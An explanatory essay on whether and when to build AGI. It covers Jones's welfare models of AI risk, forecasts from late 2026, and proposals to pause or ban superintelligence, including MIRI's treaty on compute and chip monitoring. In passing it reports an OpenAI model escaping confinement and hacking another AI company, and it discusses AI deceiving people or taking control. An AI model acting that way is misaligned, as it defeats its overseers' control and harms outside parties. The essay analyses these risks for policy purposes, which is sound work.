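# Whether and When to Build AGI: The Economics of Going Ahead, Pausing or Banning

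## The choice between building AGI now, later or never

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. Such systems could speed up research, raise incomes and find cures for cancer and heart disease. They might also escape human control and kill everyone. Economists who model the problem call the probability of that outcome existential risk. Anyone able to build AGI would have to decide whether the gains justify the risk and when to take it, because a society that declines to build AGI this year can usually still build it next year.

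Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, turned this choice into a welfare calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asked under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress and under what conditions it should stop. Jones suspects that an AI capable of transforming economic growth is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. If so, anyone who dismisses the risk because they expect AI to be weak should expect modest benefits too.

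### Forecasts in late 2026

Some well-known forecasts now put superintelligence much sooner because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve any problem in a high-school competition, and in 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cited this progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* to explain a change of mind. Earlier in the year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

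Two weeks later Patel interviewed two researchers who disagree about this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance before 2029 above 50%. They differ mainly over a feedback loop in which better AI finds ways to make still better AI with the same computer chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks the loop will probably improve AI a great deal once AI does all the research. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be that confident. Both think the chance is high enough that the world needs a plan.

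Kokotajlo's group had already shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the shortest forecasts.

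Larger panels expect a longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it had to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

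The recent record somewhat favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. But 18 months is a short period, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found none of them especially reliable. A planner in December 2026 has to allow for AGI next year and for AGI in the 2040s.

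A bill in Congress would permanently ban superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported on 23 September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In early December its sponsor, Senator Bernie Sanders, asked Congress to pause advanced AI as well (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Calls for a pause go back at least to a 2023 open letter. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing is both infeasible and undesirable, and wants developers to slow down instead. The argument will soon move to a new Congress, since the Democrats take over both houses in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

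### Four options

Society can launch AGI now, launch it after a delay, choose never to launch it, or launch it and later switch it off, if that is still possible. A pause delays the launch for a fixed time or until some condition is met, while a permanent ban aims to prevent it forever.

A later legislature can repeal a ban on AGI, so in practice "never" is a decision to wait that each generation has to renew. Waiting leaves the choice open, whereas an extinction can't be undone, so waiting has an advantage over launching whenever launching is irreversible. But during the wait, people go without the higher incomes from AGI, and some die of diseases it might have cured.

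Whether society can stop after launching changes the calculation a good deal, and Jones has a separate model for each case. In one, AI carries an annual risk, δ (delta), for as long as people use it. They can run it for some years, switch it off and keep the wealth they have gained. At δ = 1%, ten years of use carry a total risk of about 9.5%, and a society that becomes uneasy after five years can quit having run only about half of that. In Jones's other model the whole danger falls at the moment of launch, as a one-time risk, p. A society facing p = 9.5% cannot take half the risk and then reconsider. (Jones writes δ for both quantities, although one is a yearly rate and the other the probability of a single event.)

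Developing AI, which means building and training a system, is also different from deploying it, which means putting it to use. Jones's models concern only deployment. In them, the AI already exists and the danger comes from using it. A ban on public release alone would fit those models, but it would miss two dangers that Lifland and colleagues stress. A company can use an unreleased system to help design its successor, and a foreign government can steal the recipe for training it. However, a halt to development prevents more than a halt to deployment, including some of the work that might make the system safer.

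### Utility and the value of a year of life

Economists compare the options by their expected utility. Utility, u(c), is the well-being a person gets in a year from consumption c (the goods and services they use). Death counts as zero. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose life without AGI gives 6 units a year, life after a successful launch gives 8, and the launch carries a 10% risk of extinction. Launching then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is higher than 6. At a 30% risk, it falls to 5.6, and society should hold back. The break-even risk, at which both options have the same expected utility, is 25%.

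So a great deal depends on how much better than 6 life with AGI would be, and more money does not raise well-being in proportion. A thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The parameter γ (gamma), the curvature of utility, measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, to a quarter if γ = 2 and to an eighth if γ = 3. Jones uses a standard formula with this property:

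u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Without it, the formula would give a negative number whenever γ is above 1, which would mean that every life is worse than death. To choose ū, Jones needs to know how much people will pay to stay alive.

Economists infer this from small risks. If each of 10,000 workers will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying for an extra $1,000, the group receives $10 million for one expected death, and $10 million is the value of a statistical life. Nobody in the group would sell his or her own life for that sum. Jones takes about $10 million as typical for an American aged 40 who might live another 40 years:

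$10,000,000 ÷ 40 years = $250,000 per year of life

$250,000 ÷ $40,000 of yearly consumption per person ≈ 6

A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption. Jones calls this ratio v(c) and defines it as u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The 6 is rough because simple division treats a year of life at 79 as worth the same today as a year at 40. If people discount later years at 2% annually, the same $10 million implies about $365,000 a year, or nine years' consumption. A higher ratio makes any risk of death harder to justify.

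With today's American consumption set at 1, v(c) = 6 means that today's utility is also 6. The rest follows from the formula:

| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 7.00 | 6.50 |

If γ = 1 (log utility), a hundredfold rise in consumption makes life 77% better, and further increases continue to improve it. If γ = 2, no amount of wealth can make life more than a sixth better than it already is for an average American. A planner with log utility will therefore accept a far higher risk of extinction than one with γ = 2. The value of a year of life, v(c), also rises faster with consumption when γ is higher. Doubling consumption raises it from 6 to 6.7 if γ = 1, but to 13 if γ = 2, so richer people have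 less reason to risk extinction for further growth.

These figures cover consumption only. AI that lengthened lives would add years of utility instead of pushing each year closer to its ceiling.

### Discounting and the social planner

Launching or waiting affects people for centuries, so the models also need a rule for adding up well-being over time. The discount rate, ρ (rho), is the rate at which the weight on future well-being falls each year. At ρ = 1%, a good year a century from now counts for 37% as much as a good year today, and at 2% it counts for 14%. A constant well-being of u per year that lasts forever is worth u/ρ in total, which at 1% equals a hundred years of well-being at today's weight.

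If AGI would bring a permanent and constant gain, postponing it by a year loses about 1% of the gain's total value at ρ = 1%, and about 2% at ρ = 2%. Patient planners can therefore justify waiting a long time for a modest reduction in risk. The rate ρ applies to well-being, not money. Even when ρ is zero, γ makes an extra dollar in a richer future worth less than one today.

The social planner is an imagined single decision-maker who maximises the welfare of everyone counted. The planner has no rivals, so nobody else can launch first. The modeller chooses whom to count, and this choice matters a lot when one possible outcome is that no future people exist. Jones's planner adds up individual well-being, so it is indifferent between the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same odds either way. Many people think the risk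 of extinction is much worse, and Jones accepts that this view could justify more caution.

### What a model can settle

None of this modeling yields the probability of extinction. Jones tries annual risks of 1% and 2% and describes both as "completely made up". With log utility, moving from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from decades of AI use to none at all. The exercise is still useful because a model of this kind can show which assumptions determine the answer, and so which disagreements are worth pursuing. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account for general readers from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

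The probabilities have to come from people's judgement, and people do not always forecast the event in the model, which is extinction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, but a disaster need not kill everyone. Kokotajlo expects that AI with aims its makers did not intend will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, but does not think that everyone will probably be dead by then. Using either forecast as a value of p would require an estimate of how often a loss of control ends in extinction.

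Amodei makes a different objection, that people talk about AI as though it were a roll of dice with fixed odds. In Amodei's view, the odds depend on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold back a system that looks wrong. If that is right, p can change with time and effort, and even a society that wants AGI may do better to launch it later than the earliest possible date.

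Such a society might wait for three reasons. Researchers may be able to make AI safer before the launch. Society may learn in the meantime whether AI is harmful at all. And ordinary economic growth may make people richer first, which changes both what they would risk losing and how much they could still gain.

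## What proposed pauses and bans would forbid, and what would end them

A government that decides to wait must specify what developers may not do and what would let them resume. Proposals since 2023 differ on what to restrict (training, research, hardware or deployment), the threshold above which the restriction applies, how long it lasts, what ends it, and who decides. Whether a proposal is called a pause or a ban matters less than what would end the restriction.

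### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The request covered only training and gave no measure of "more powerful". Few people expected a voluntary or compulsory slowdown, according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Neither happened, and the laboratories went on to train much stronger systems.

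Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause would have achieved little anyway, because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Amodei compares using them to study the dangers of later AI with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so Amodei now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument about 2023 is a good objection to a pause for safety research, but a weaker one to a pause for writing rules and training inspectors, because that work did not depend on how capable the models were.

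Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its technology outran its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025. Under these promises, work continues until someone finds a danger, and the company itself decides whether anyone has. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that no company has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. OpenAI is a partial exception, since Semafor reported that it stopped training one model, but only after the model had escaped confinement and hacked another AI company.

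In October 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed the Statement on Superintelligence. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the statement demands a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would have no end date, and the signatories did not say who would judge whether either condition had been met. Experts disagree so widely about the danger that a consensus could take decades, though a government in a hurry might declare one much sooner.

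Public support is no easier to establish, since polls about AI often measure something other than support for a pause or ban. A recent poll by the Associated Press and NORC found 53% of Americans "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Someone with that concern might be satisfied by cleaner data centres and not object to superintelligence.

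In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction, and they call for a global ban. If they are right, the one-time risk p is close to 1 and no increase in wealth could justify a launch. A national ban would not be enough, in their view, because a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. Their argument leaves open that better techniques or a much better understanding could one day make superintelligence safe to build. It does not support a ban with a fixed term, since neither of those arrives on a set date.

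### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, drafted a treaty for a ban in November 2025. Their premise is weaker than the book's. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely. But a welfare model can still favor a launch at 10% risk, as it did in the earlier example, where success raised yearly utility from 6 to 8. The case for waiting at 10% needs something more, such as a smaller gain, concern for future generations, or a good prospect that time will lower the risk. Scher and colleagues rely mostly on the last of these.

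The proposed limits on training are set in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Nobody could train a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would need neither. Some models that existed in 2025 exceeded the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI, and work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

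Owners of more than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP. A hidden cluster under the limit could therefore do some unapproved training, but it would need about four years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP.

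To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant devices on them might later replace some of the visits.

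A limit on computing power would soon stop working if researchers could still improve their methods. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence.

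An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other states. The proposal leaves the conditions for ending the agreement open to negotiation. It suggests requiring a field of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) with years of demonstrated success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the AI. According to the proposal, a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so governments should prepare for one lasting decades.

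Scher and colleagues argue against letting development run for now and pausing later. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, they write, so a government that waits for a clear signal may get it too late. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, or one that can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must also control who runs it, which is more invasive. Delay also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. Part of this has already happened. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors across the industry, so an agreement signed now would probably have to restrict the use of some existing systems as well as the training of new ones.

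The draft acknowledges several drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. The draft also concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

### Building an off switch first

A government that is unsure about a halt could first make one possible. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Barnett and Scher proposed an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI everywhere. Governments could later use it to halt the development and deployment of the most advanced systems worldwide. The halt would last until the field had "justified confidence" that work could resume without catastrophic risk, which might again take decades.

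Barnett and Scher compare this plan with a US government race for dominance, today's light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only under the off switch and halt, but the ratings are their own judgement, and they already favoured a halt. The off switch itself has broader appeal because building it doesn't commit anyone to using it. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 2% could support it alongside someone who thinks it is 50%. But a system able to stop AI everywhere needs most of the inspections of a full treaty, and many people who would oppose the treaty will oppose the system too.

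In July 2026, 1,224 AI workers signed a petition with a similar but more modest purpose. They wanted regulation to "pace the frontier" and buy time, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported them. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories want government-backed checks because a company that slows down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. OpenAI said the need would arise "at some point in the future", according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

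### The political argument in late 2026

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

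Some proposals would slow AI development without pausing it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says progress will remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could train and sell a significantly more capable model but could not use it to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

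Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the longer period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement. Even so, the delays are far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks necessary. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China insists on racing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the laboratories to a driver in thick fog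 near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop.

In March, Senator Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards (Sanders, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*). In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Developers would have to submit plans before they began and get approval before they released anything to the public (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

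The permanent ban would cover more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call a system that matches humans AGI. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might already qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, these definitions could cover AI that people already use. The summary gives no numerical threshold, so a regulator or a court would have to decide where the ban starts.

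Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, although the new Congress may be more receptive. British legislators also have a bill to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

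Opponents of a pause object for different reasons. Amodei argues that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first and would withhold its great benefits. Amodei also considers a pause unnecessary because careful developers can make AI safe, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objects to concentrated power and does not want superintelligence "restricted to a few institutions". President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, that America was far ahead of China, and that it would reject any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar rejects leaving the matter to companies, since no other industry is allowed to set safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

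The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The United States has also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei would like the two countries to take three further steps, from easiest to hardest: ban obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, test models before release, and limit how fast AI can improve itself (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

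| Proposal | What it restricts | Threshold | How long | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training | More powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The term runs out | Laboratories |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development | Superintelligence | No date | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Training, research and chips | 10²⁴ FLOP; 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Possibly decades | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards | Council led by the US and China |
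| Sanders–Casar pause, 2026 | Development of advanced AI | No figure in the summary | No date | A regulator has rules and a review process | Federal department |
| Sanders–Casar ban, 2026 | Development and deployment | Matches or exceeds humans broadly, or could disempower humanity | Permanent | Only repeal | Congress |
| Amodei's waiting period, 2026 | Use of a new model in AI research | Significantly greater capabilities | 60–90 days at first | The term runs out, unless an agency extends it | Government agency |

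### When nobody can show that the condition is met

When a fixed-term pause ends, developers can start again whether or not anyone has solved the problem, and anyone who wants a longer pause must win the argument again. Under a conditional ban, developers must make the case for resuming, and the ban continues until they succeed. The Sanders–Casar pause also has a condition, but it requires only that a regulator exists and has written rules. A government could meet that condition with weak rules while AI remained as dangerous as before.

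The burden of proof matters most when no test could establish beforehand that a superintelligence is safe. A conditional ban would then become permanent, even if the superintelligence would in fact be safe and nobody had chosen a permanent ban. There could easily be no such test. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure, but under their agreement researchers could train only much weaker systems. If researchers can learn as little about superintelligence from weak systems as Amodei thinks they could learn about today's models from those of 2023, no record of success with weak systems would be enough to end the ban.

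Whether this would be a mistake depends on the real risk. Take the earlier figures of 6 units of well-being a year without AGI and 8 after a successful launch, with a discount rate of 1%. Assume also that waiting teaches nobody anything, makes AI no safer and leaves incomes unchanged. Total expected well-being is then:

| One-time risk | Launch now | Pause ten years, then launch | Ban that never ends |
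|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 760 | 745 | 600 |
| 30% | 560 | 564 | 600 |

At a 5% risk, making launch depend on a condition that nobody can satisfy loses 160 units, about a fifth of the value of launching now. At a 30% risk, it prevents a bad gamble that a ten-year pause would only postpone. The value of the pause always falls between the values of launching now and never launching, because the pause is ten years without AGI followed by the same launch. A fixed pause can therefore be the best choice only if something improves during it.

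In case the condition for lifting a ban proves impossible to meet, legislators could make the ban expire unless they vote to renew it. They could also ask developers to show that the risk is below some maximum, which is easier than showing that AI is safe, though someone would still have to estimate the risk. A treaty might end in a worse way, with countries leaving because they suspect a secret project. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders with such suspicions may have to weigh the danger of the project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

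## Using AI until society is rich enough to switch it off

In Jones's first model, people use AI until more growth is no longer worth the danger, then switch it off, whereas a pause or a ban stops AI before people use it. The model takes only a few lines of algebra.

### The stopping rule

Consumption per person starts at c0 and grows at rate g while the AI runs. After T years of use it has reached

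c = c0 × exp(gT)

where exp is the exponential function, the usual way to write continuous growth. Each year of use also carries the annual AI risk δ, so the probability that humanity survives all T years is

S = exp(−δT)

With g = 10% and δ = 1%, ten years of use multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90.5% chance of survival. Survivors then consume c every year from then on. For N people and a discount rate of ρ, that future is worth N × u(c)/ρ, and the planner picks the T that maximises

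exp(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ

Suppose the planner considers one more year of AI. With probability δ everyone dies, and each person loses u(c) in every later year. Otherwise consumption rises by g × c, and each extra unit adds u′(c) to well-being, again in every later year. The extra year is worth having as long as

g × u′(c) × c > δ × u(c)

Dividing both sides by u′(c) × c leaves g on one side and δ × v(c) on the other, where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. So the planner runs the AI until consumption reaches the level c* at which

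v(c*) = g/δ

and then switches it off.

Population and the discount rate cancel out because N/ρ multiplies both the gain and the loss. A larger population increases both the number of people who would be enriched and the number who could be lost. A more patient planner gives more weight to later years of wealth, but also to the later years of life that extinction would destroy.

Population cancels out of the rule only if AI leaves the number of people unchanged. In Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model, population can grow at a rate n while the AI runs, and the rule becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n). Population growth of 0.5% would offset half of a 1% risk and raise the ratio from 10 to 20. If n were above δ, the planner would never stop, because the new people would more than make up for the chance of losing everyone. This result follows from adding up well-being across however many people exist,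 and many people would reject it.

The value of a year of life rises with wealth for two reasons. A richer person has a better life to lose (u(c) is higher). And if γ is above 1, a 10% raise adds less to well-being the richer a person already is. With log utility, a 10% raise is worth the same to everyone, so only the first reason applies and v(c) rises slowly. With γ = 2, doubling consumption halves the value of the next 10% raise. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs. People who already live well have more use for extra years of life than for more goods.

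### Working the numbers

Jones sets g at 10%, which is a generous assumption about AI, since American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. A year of life is worth six years' consumption today, so v(c) is 6. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until v(c) reaches 10.

For γ = 2, with today's consumption set at 1, the calculation goes as follows:

- Utility is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 today.
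- One more unit of consumption adds u′(c) = 1/c², so u′(c) × c = 1/c.
- The value of a year of life is v(c) = (7 − 1/c) ÷ (1/c) = 7c − 1.
- Setting 7c* − 1 = 10 gives c* = 11/7, or about 1.57 times today's consumption.
- At 10% growth, reaching 11/7 takes T = log(11/7) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 4.5 years.
- The risk of extinction over that time is 1 − exp(−0.01 × 4.5) ≈ 4%.

The same steps give the other rows. The last column isn't in Jones's table, but it follows from the same formulas.

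| γ | v(c) | Consumption at switch-off (today = 1) | Years of use, T | Risk of extinction | Expected well-being compared with never using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | +12% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | +1.4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | +0.7% |

A 55-fold rise is slightly more than the present gap between the United States and the least developed countries. To get it, a planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. But expected well-being rises by only 12%, because the chance of extinction offsets most of the gain. With γ = 2 or 3, even the best possible policy yields hardly any gain.

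Running the AI for too long is a much worse mistake than stopping too early. If γ is 2 but society assumes log utility (γ = 1) and runs the AI for 40 years, expected well-being falls 22% below what it would have been without AI. If γ is 1 but society stops after 4.5 years, expected well-being is still 3% higher than without AI, though it could have been 12% higher. A planner who thought the two values equally likely would stop after about ten years, much closer to 4.5 years than to 40.

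At δ = 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should stop at once for all three values of γ. The curvature γ doesn't affect this result because Jones chooses ū so that v(c) is 6 today in every case. It therefore affects when to stop using AI, but not whether to start.

Starting to use AI is worthwhile only if the growth rate, g, is more than six times the annual risk, δ. At 10% growth, the highest acceptable annual risk is about 1.7%. As risk rises toward that level, the best period of use shortens quickly, but without a sudden jump. With log utility, it is 40 years at a 1% risk, about 7 years at 1.5% and 2.5 years at 1.6%.

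The growth rate is about as uncertain as the risk. Jones points out that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without pushing American growth above 2%. One explanation is that the tasks people cannot yet automate hold back everything else. If AI raised growth to only 5%, a 1% annual risk would already be too high. Full automation of research could make growth explode, but with γ = 2 even growth of 30% a year would justify only about five years of use, because people would approach the ceiling on well-being sooner.

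The results also depend on the starting value of 6. At a 1% risk, raising it to 9, the figure that allows for discounting, cuts the period of AI use from 40 years to 10 under log utility, and from 4.5 years to less than one under γ = 2.

### What T measures

In Jones's model, society runs the AI until it is rich and then switches it off. This is nearly the opposite of waiting until society is rich to switch the AI on. People in the model become less willing to take the risk as they grow richer, so a society with γ = 2 that had already reached 1.57 times today's consumption through ordinary growth would never switch the AI on at a 1% risk.

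The planner ignores risk that people have already survived. After four years without a disaster, the planner still weighs the next year's growth against its danger. If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, δ rises with use and the time to stop comes sooner than in the table, however safe the first years were.

The model is also static, so all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society chooses how much AI to use, then either dies out or lives at the new level of consumption forever. A summary of Jones's May 2023 lecture by Markus' Academy, an online seminar series at Princeton, describes T as the intensity with which society uses AI and "years of use" as a way to picture it. So T = 40 does not mean switching the AI off in 2066, and the model cannot be used to decide whether to launch in 2027 or 2040.

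Spreading the growth and the risk over time leaves the stopping rule unchanged if the economy wouldn't grow without AI. In practice, it would grow somewhat. When Houlden spread the risk over time and added ordinary growth of 2% a year, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15 in one case with nearly logarithmic utility. The period is shorter because AI that brings 10% growth adds only eight points, and because extinction destroys a future that would have grown richer without AI. The discount rate also matters again. With exact log utility and a 1% risk, the planner uses AI for 15 years at ρ = 4%, for 10 years at ρ = 2%, and not at all at ρ = 1%.

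### Who would want to stop sooner

The planner works with average consumption, but people start from very different levels. With γ = 2 everyone would like to stop when their own consumption reaches about $63,000 a year, which is 11/7 of today's American average. People who are further from that level want to run the AI for longer, and accept more risk to get started:

| Consumption today | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Highest annual risk worth starting | Years of use at δ = 1% |
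|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 4.0% | 11.5 |
| $40,000 | 6 | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0.8% | 0 |

These figures assume that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year. Poor people have a reason to accept the risk only if they share in the growth. If most of it went to the owners of AI companies, and someone living on $20,000 gained only 2% a year, the highest risk that person should accept would fall from 4% to 0.8%.

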